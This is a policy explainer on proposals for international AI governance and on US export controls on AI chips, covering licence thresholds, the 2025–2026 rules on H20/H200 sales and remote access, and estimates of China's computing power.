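The company proposals leave most governments with little to do. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) instead proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify countries whose rules and regulators met them. National regulators would oversee the companies, which should ease fears that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets.

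Trade restrictions would pressure countries to join. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries. For example, if Brazil were certified and a neighbour were not, a Brazilian carmaker that used the neighbour's AI in its products could lose its customers in other member countries.

Sanctions are usually less effective because each country would rather keep trading and let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that enforce the trade restrictions, so a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own market access. They borrow the idea partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits each country's safety oversight, and if the US regulator finds that a country does not meet the international standards, it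 can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States.

The AI behind a product is much harder to trace than an aircraft. A customs officer can read the registration on a plane's tail, but cannot tell by looking at a gearbox which model helped design it. Members would have to rely on paperwork from companies that have a reason to hide which model they used.

China could seek a certificate like any other country. If it refused, members would have to restrict goods from the world's largest exporter, because Chinese factories increasingly use Chinese AI. Few governments would do that over a testing standard. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a smaller group that could expand later. Such a group might agree sooner but would have less economic weight at first.

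### The nuclear precedent

The nuclear system that Altman and Lehane cite combines inspection with conditions on exports. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Other members may sell them such material, or the equipment to process it, only under IAEA safeguards. Since 1992, the exporting countries in the Nuclear Suppliers Group have generally required inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities before a sale.

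Most of the inspectors' work is accounting. A country declares how much nuclear material it has, and inspectors weigh samples, seal containers and install cameras. The opening stock, plus what arrives, minus what leaves or is used, should equal the closing stock. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a gap of that size in the accounts is alarming.

The system has had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites until 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In 2008 suppliers made an exception to their own rule for India, which they wanted as a partner, although it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but relies on governments to act.

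Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that each country regulate its own frontier developers. Developers would have to notify the government before a large training run, protect the finished model from theft and share their safety tests. In time, regulators could block a release. An international agency would check that national rules met shared safeguards. Under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", countries without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Belfield would track the chips with unique identity numbers, a registry and random audits.

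In one respect, chips suit this kind of control even better than nuclear equipment does. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that the nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips are also physical, so a country that sends them abroad has fewer at home.

An inventory check can reveal missing nuclear material but not a stolen AI model, because a spy who copies the model's parameters leaves the original in place. Seals and cameras that can confirm eight kilograms of plutonium never left a building cannot rule out that someone copied a file over a network. Once a developer publishes the weights, inspectors cannot recall them. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a country cut off from new chips could still use a copy. The chips it already owns can keep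 working for years, whereas a reactor eventually needs more fuel.

Controls on chips work mainly before training, and even then they can weaken with time. Several governments have used 10^26 computing operations as the threshold for extra scrutiny. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Training at the threshold would take about 32,000 of these chips running for 90 days, which would be hard to hide. If better algorithms achieved the same result with a tenth of the computing, about 3,200 chips would be enough. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if significant algorithmic improvements, or methods of training across scattered sites, meant that progress no longer depended on huge concentrations of chips.

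His scheme links chip controls most closely to the export of testing standards. It would also change the purpose of the controls. China could qualify for chips by setting up a certified regime, whereas supporters of the existing controls mainly want to keep China behind. A government can hardly pursue both aims with the same chips, because a promise to sell to China once it meets the standard is worthless if the government never intends to sell.

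### What governments have asked for

Many governments want firmer rules than the companies' voluntary plans provide. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that 22 political leaders endorsed, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission. They asked for compulsory pre-deployment testing by independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses defined capability thresholds, according to Hindustan Times (2026).

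Leaders from at least five of the Network's ten members signed the statement, so some signatories already have testers who work together. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The statement leaves the thresholds, and any penalty for crossing them, to later negotiation.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. It included France and some of the companies but committed them to less. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves companies room to refuse. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked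 countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The final phase of the NPT negotiations took about three years, and those negotiators had a much clearer idea of what inspectors would measure.

| Proposal | Who tests | Power of the tester | Why join | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
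| Altman's forum (July 2026) | Independent experts would analyse models | No stated power to block a release | Access to frontier models | A possible member in Lehane's May version |
| OpenAI's common standards (September 2026) | National institutes | None over releases | Comparable results and incident warnings | Not among the countries listed |
| Hassabis's body | An industry-funded American body | Could eventually keep a model off the US market | No membership for countries; developers want to sell in the US | Rules would cover its models, with no means of compelling tests |
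| Amodei's agency | A federal agency, with outside evaluators at the companies | Could block unsafe models | No membership for countries | Separate safety talks, with chip controls kept |
| SAFA (planned) | Undecided | Sets standards and accredits auditors | No membership for countries | No announced role |
| Trager and colleagues | National regulators, which an international body audits | Uncertified countries lose trade | Access to members' markets | Could seek a certificate |
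| Belfield | Companies at first, later independent testers | Regulators could refuse a release; uncertified countries lose chips | Access to advanced chips | Could qualify |
| The 22 leaders' call | Independent evaluators | Left to negotiation | Shared expertise and incident reports | Did not sign |

Only the two academic schemes would use chips to pressure countries. The companies' proposals rely on access to models or to the American market, or simply on being useful, so a US-led testing regime could exist without chip controls. The schemes that penalize countries would also need the most agreement between governments.

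### Why Washington objects

The Trump administration wants other countries to use American standards but does not want an international body to govern AI. Its AI Action Plan said in summer 2025 that many international efforts promoted burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values, or reflected the influence of Chinese companies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. When OpenAI suggested its IAEA-like body, it was unclear whether the White House would accept guidelines that included China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

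The administration objects to slowing down mainly because officials fear that any pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up (Reuters, in The Standard, 2026). Trump said the United States already had guardrails and that China would benefit from doubts about AI development. At the UN in September, he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

Fear of losing time is a better argument against a general pause than against testing. A 30-day review would delay a release by a month at most, which is short compared with a lead of 12 months or more, and the developer could keep training its next model in the meantime. The concern about sovereignty is harder to answer, because a body that could penalise countries for weak rules could also penalise the United States, which has no federal law on frontier testing.

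At home, the administration has chosen what Trump calls "tremendous self-policing". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the White House accord of September has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump described it as "morally binding". This makes it hard for American diplomats to ask other countries for more than self-policing.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told Fox Business in May that the United States and China might agree on cyber standards because neither wants rogue groups to misuse AI, though he expected limited results. A forum that compares methods and leaves every decision to governments would fit the administration's position, but a certification scheme with trade penalties would not.

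### Are the companies writing their own rules?

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, makes this objection in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Companies want one set of rules because conflicting national laws cost them money. If they also choose the scope, they can limit the standards to technical questions and leave out competition or the effects on the public, while governments still appear to be acting. Wheeler would accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

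His examples are from finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, can blacklist countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. Both show that a small group of countries can write standards that others follow. But banks everywhere need access to the main financial centres, while a country can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

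Competitors of the leading AI companies may lose the most. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that the leading companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for regulation, which he thought might amount to "moat digging". People in the industry have the same worry about SAFA, particularly for open-weight developers who might have to meet standards they didn't help write.

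OpenAI responds that frontier labs already set most of their own rules, and that public standards with independent checks would reduce their power. It wants binding requirements only for the few companies at the frontier and says industry standards should complement the law. Hassabis would also exempt start-ups and give independent experts a majority on his proposed board. These safeguards are reasonable, but most depend on a law Congress has not passed or a board that does not exist. Until they are in place, the companies write the rules, and SAFA would let that continue if it had no government oversight.

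### Would other countries accept American leadership?

The body Hassabis describes would decide which models reach the American market, and might in practice decide when other countries get them too. TechCentral points out that no African government would have a say in it. The board would include people from the US government but from no other government. Other countries also have reason to worry because in June the US government temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful models, and it would keep the legal powers it used to do so even if the standards body were created.

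Altman told G7 leaders that OpenAI, as an American company, would follow US law, but he tried to reassure them that it recognised "the sovereignty of the democratic nations in this room" (The Star, *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*, 2026). If US law conflicts with that sovereignty, however, US law will determine what OpenAI can sell abroad.

A stronger, practical reply is that American companies build most frontier models, so a regime without the United States would have few of the most capable ones to test before release. The nuclear system is also unequal, since the treaty recognises five countries as nuclear powers and exempts them from the inspections it requires of everyone else. Most countries joined anyway because they thought the alternative was worse. But in return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament.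 Altman's offer of access is the nearest equivalent to the promise to share technology, and governments would want to know who could withdraw it.

Trager and colleagues would give countries without frontier developers seats on the board of their organisation, alongside technical experts and civil society. That would make American leadership easier to accept, but Washington would have to accept decisions it could not control. Without such a concession, some governments may seek other arrangements. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to outline his ideas at the group's meeting in Florida later in December 2026. British testers would still depend on American companies for early access to most frontier models.

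## What do the US chip export controls forbid?

The US chip export controls forbid few sales outright. Mostly they require the seller to apply for a licence. The rules for a sale depend on how powerful the chip is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it. Since 2022, BIS has repeatedly changed which sales need a licence and how readily it approves them. Belfield's plan would allow sales of advanced chips only to countries with sound rules for AI developers, a condition the existing controls don't include.

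### How a control works

BIS publishes a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for some destinations. The most powerful AI chips have the code 3A090, and servers containing them have 4A090. An exporter finds its product on the list, then checks the country and the buyer. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to send chips anywhere to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo. For example, they needed a licence to send chips to an Alibaba office in Frankfurt.

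The chance of getting a licence depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they start without a preferred answer. Many companies don't apply when they expect a refusal. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved one group of chips to case-by-case review and expected the change to add about 100 applications a year (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

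The Entity List restricts exports to named companies and people. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decide whom to add. In November 2026 they added Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, and six other companies in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule cited a "significant risk" of chips reaching unauthorised users, but no case of it happening. Anyone who wants to send these companies goods covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will refuse by default.

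US export controls also cover goods made abroad. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of them. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States, but the foreign direct product rule still puts it under US law because TSMC makes it with American technology. The chip stays under US law even after a foreign company builds it into a server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

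Chris McGuire, who used to work on export controls at the National Security Council, complained that BIS had not applied a foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed's listing. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), this means chips made abroad could still reach the company unless other US rules covered them. Other rules probably do cover advanced AI chips. BIS has a separate foreign direct product rule for them that applies worldwide, and sending them to Singapore has required a licence since 19 November 2026 in any case.

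### Total processing performance

BIS measures a chip's computing power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers usually count that as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, TPP is the maker's advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each number the chip works on.

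Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,832. It works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so the TPP is the same.

BIS also adds up the TPP of many chips. Since November 2026, a seller has needed a licence to supply a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing by 15,832 gives roughly 750 H100s (758, to be exact). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) worked out approximate figures for other chips:

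| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to stay below the limits that BIS set in October 2023. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368. The main limit was 4,800. A lower limit of 2,400 applied to chips with a moderate TPP per square millimetre, and the H20 was just over 1% below it. BIS also restricted chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they had at least 3.2 TPP per square millimetre. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, which gives it 2.9 TPP per square millimetre.

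TPP doesn't measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which often limits how fast it runs a trained model. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, more than the H100, so it was good for running models even though it was weak for training them. Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025.

### The first rules, from 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* calls this the biggest shift in decades in US policy on technology exports to China. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two legal chips, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but had slower connections.

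BIS released two further rules on 17 October 2023. They replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density (TPP per square millimetre), which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting chips in a "gray zone" just below the new limits, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The rules also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, including much of the Middle East, and to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere.

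The 2023 rules still allowed sales of the H20. They were also unclear about whether Chinese companies could rent chips in someone else's data centre, and many did. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies (ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, well out of proportion to the size of their economies.

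In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip, to the export controls. It also created two new foreign direct product rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm. A January 2025 rule dealt with chips that Chinese companies design and order from foreign factories. It required the factories to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless, for example, the designer was on an approved list.

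### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the country's tier. It released the rule on 13 January 2025, published it two days later and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The top tier was 18 close allies, which could import chips fairly freely. China and other arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier and could get almost none.

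Most countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, were in between. Companies there could have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Larger orders would have counted towards a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027, about 50,000 H100s, unless the buyer had a special authorisation. The rule would have made renting chips harder for Chinese companies, since it limited how many chips data centres in places like Malaysia could import. It also restricted the export of some models' trained parameters. Its supporters saw it as a bargaining tool.

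Allies and American technology companies objected that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. On 12 May 2025, three days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). BIS promised a replacement, which took 18 months.

The older controls stayed in force in the meantime. Saudi Arabia's Humain and the United Arab Emirates' G42, for instance, needed licences to buy Nvidia chips, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed them to buy up to 35,000 each. In guidance published with its May announcement, BIS warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere could break US law, because their makers had probably violated American controls. Data centres that trained models for Chinese companies were a warning sign of military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS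 Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. But BIS did not ban renting chips as such, so the rental business kept growing.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, but in July it assured the company that it would grant those licences (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). Bessent admitted that the H20 had been part of trade talks in which the United States wanted rare-earth minerals from China. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

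On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. By TPP, an H200 is almost seven times as powerful as an H20. The deal did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or the coming Rubin generation, according to IANS's *Trump clears conditional NVIDIA H200 sales to China; Warren warns risk* (2025).

Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that American sales would give Huawei less reason to catch up. Stewart Baker, a former NSA official, called it "a delusion" to think that H200s could keep China dependent on American chips. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) quotes both men.

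BIS released the rule for these sales on 13 January 2026, and it took effect on 15 January. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, so BIS now counts the quality that made the H20 attractive. AMD's MI325X, at 20,919 TPP, just fits, while Nvidia's B200 is far above the limit. To have its application reviewed case by case, an exporter must certify that:

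- sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need
- China's total will be no more than 50% of what US customers have received of the same chip, measured in TPP
- no military or intelligence user will get the chips or remote access to them
- the Chinese buyer screens its own customers and has described its physical security
- an independent laboratory based in the United States will test every shipment there before export, though it may test only a sample of the chips

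For example, if American customers had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000. The count begins when the chip first went on sale, so it includes chips that American companies bought long before the rule. The laboratory confirms the TPP and memory speed, which stops a seller from passing off a stronger chip as an H200.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial for chips shipped to China from a third country or to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

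The government collects the 25% payment through a separate import tariff on chips, which has the same performance thresholds as the BIS rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they must go to the United States for inspection before going to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The government probably taxes the chips as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

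### Licences for nearly 900,000 chips

Congress usually keeps export licence data confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the figures on AI chips for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS thus approved about a quarter of the chips, whereas under a presumption of denial it would have approved few or none.

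The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. All three are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. The export rules define military users separately, so a company on that list can still get a licence. Critics of the H200 policy can fairly question the value of the certification about military use.

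Approved chips are not always delivered. Mathur (2026), in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, found large orders marked "not shipped", including the 75,000 AMD chips approved for the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. The approval figures are good evidence of what the US government was willing to allow, but not of how much computing power China gained.

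### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS finally announced a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 November 2026 and filed the text for public inspection the next day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies even though BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The law firm WilmerHale takes that as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all.

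The most important change is the 12,000,000 TPP limit. Suppose a data centre in Norway rents 700 H100s to ByteDance. That is about 11.1 million TPP, which is under the new limit. If ByteDance rents another 100, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and the data centre needs a licence. Splitting the chips between two sites doesn't avoid the licence requirement if a network joins them into one system. Renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid it either, because BIS also counts a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company.

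Sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are. If a foreign data centre operator won't or can't say who rents its chips, BIS will presume the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before the sale. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

The limit is low for training. A company using 758 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But a Chinese developer running finished models might stay below the limit at each site by spreading its users over several unconnected data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more of their training at home and to run models overseas. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, since a chip that stays in the country is not an export.

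The licence requirement exempts recommendation systems, which rank products or videos for users. ByteDance could in principle rent any number of chips to choose TikTok videos, but it couldn't use the same chips for a chatbot, because the exemption covers only systems that do nothing but make recommendations. The seller must also report the arrangement to BIS.

Separately, sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Microsoft, for example, can still equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence if its supplier sends monthly reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion as the reason for choosing these five countries, and allows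 the commerce secretary to add more. Holland &amp; Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

BIS will consider US security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls, and how closely it works with BIS when deciding on licences for the five countries. AI testing is not among the criteria. Singapore is a member and led half of the Network's latest joint exercise, yet its companies now need licences that Kenyan companies, for example, do not.

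Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is that they won't be able to buy more chips. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect can arrive under the old rules until 21 December. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

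Lawyers dispute that BIS has the power to do all this. BIS had previously advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it authority over cloud services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule.

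BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of its existing controls. It argues that the 2023 rule, which restricts exports "for an entity" based in China, always covered a data centre if a Chinese company used more than half of its computing power. BIS thinks companies that read the rule differently should report themselves. The new control seems to be on the firmest legal ground where it restricts the sale of chips to a data centre, since export law plainly covers sales abroad. It is weaker where a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after the sale, which BIS calls a "transfer" even though the chips neither move nor change owner.

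BIS does not appear to have amended the rule by early December, but Congress may add to it. The Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips, and Reuters reports that it may become part of the annual defence bill that Congress is expected to pass in December. Nvidia offers customers software that can do this but opposes making it compulsory.

### Why the controls need allies

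The United States can control Nvidia's chips largely on its own, but it needs other countries' help to control the equipment for making rival chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japanese companies such as Tokyo Electron make other essential equipment. If American companies alone stopped selling to China, they would lose the sales, and Chinese chipmakers could buy many of the same tools from Japan and the Netherlands.

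The Dutch government has kept extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. After months of talks with Washington, Japan began requiring licences for 23 more types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's older machines that September. The American rules of October 2023 then restricted more equipment, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch controls.

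Many US allies have weaker export control laws. Their control lists mostly follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on which civilian goods with military uses to control. It decides by consensus, and Russia is a member, so it can hardly agree on strict new limits for chipmaking. EU countries can add controls on grounds of public security, as the Netherlands did, but they then have to defend them to their own exporters and often to Beijing. Few allies have anything like the foreign direct product rule, which would let them control products made elsewhere with their technology.

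Since 2022, the US controls have also restricted the support Americans can give advanced Chinese chip factories, even when no American goods are involved. This support matters because chipmaking equipment needs regular repairs and adjustment. Most allied laws focus on goods and technology and give governments less power over the work their citizens do abroad.

Washington can use its own law to fill some of these gaps, because foreign machines often contain American parts or depend on American technology. But that overrides a friendly government's decision about its own companies. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which already had controls. The November 2026 rule may cause more friction with allies. Holland & Knight warns that chip designers based in Israel can't qualify for one of the two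 kinds of authorisation that foreign factories now look for, so those without the other kind face immediate disruption.

BIS will consider the five newly listed countries' own enforcement when it reviews licences, which gives them a reason to tighten it. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

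## How far have the controls held China back?

The controls have held China back most in making AI chips, less in getting computing power, and least in building capable models. In 2026, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese developers have more computing power than Chinese chipmakers supply because they also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips, but the United States still has roughly 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. Yet the best Chinese models are only about six to eight months behind the best American ones. Supporters and opponents of the controls can both be right about the facts, because supporters tend to cite the chip figures and opponents the model figures.

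### Chips made in China

Huawei's main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so it has to use an older process that puts less computing power on each chip. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, examined whether Huawei could compensate by making more chips. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate. Even so, Huawei's computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027, because Nvidia is also making more and better chips.

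Huawei seems to be behind that schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* puts Huawei's expected 2026 output at 1.6 million chips. Chinese suppliers together could provide up to 3.5 million, including about 1 million made overseas, but Chinese demand is well over 5 million.

Other estimates are lower still. In June 2026 David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another think tank, told Congress that IFP expected Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s that year. That is 1% to 2% of the American figure of 6.89 million.

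The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS has kept from China since December 2024. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

This helps explain why some analysts are much more optimistic about Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend chips if it used all its capacity for them. A die, the piece of silicon that does the calculating, is of little use for AI without fast memory beside it. If Chinese memory makers solve their problems, Huawei's output could rise quickly.

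### How much computing power China has

IFP estimated in October 2026 that China had access to computing power equal to 4.6 million H100s and would have the equivalent of 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site. Analysts call this unit an H100-equivalent, and one Nvidia B300 counts as about 3.4 of them when measured by TPP. IFP's total includes Chinese chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP expected American designs to provide about 65% of the total in 2027.

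Chips rented abroad supplied about 24% of China's computing power and smuggled chips about 22%, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint that cites IFP. Each share is roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. Before BIS issued the November rule on remote access, IFP expected the rented amount to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

These numbers are uncertain because neither the Chinese government nor the companies publish them. Analysts have to estimate them from shipments, factory output, court cases and leaked contracts, and an error in any of these changes the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this method in April 2026 to estimate about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. IFP's higher figure could reflect six months of growth, a different method, or both.

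Another ChinaTalk writer started from demand, estimating that running and training China's AI systems takes at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and that about 20% of installed chips are working at any moment. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives a total of 2.8 million. This closely matches the April supply estimate, and the two writers did not share their results beforehand. But the total depends on the 20% figure, which is close to a guess. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million.

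A Chinese industry estimate is roughly similar. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives a national total of 2,576.5 exaflops (billion billion operations a second), from a report by the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur. If the figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the computing power of about 2.6 million H100s. That is about 1 million fewer than IFP's total excluding rented chips, and smuggled chips might account for the difference.

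Estimates of the rented share vary most. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, could only place it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, because cloud companies don't disclose who uses their chips. ServerNews describes the 16-fold American lead that IFP reports as a lead in computing power for training. It can't be a comparison of total stocks, because 16 times China's 4.6 million is about 74 million H100-equivalents, and the May post puts all the advanced AI chips sold worldwide since 2022 at about 20 million.

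### Renting in Southeast Asia

The Carnegie Endowment finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia that they accessed remotely. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

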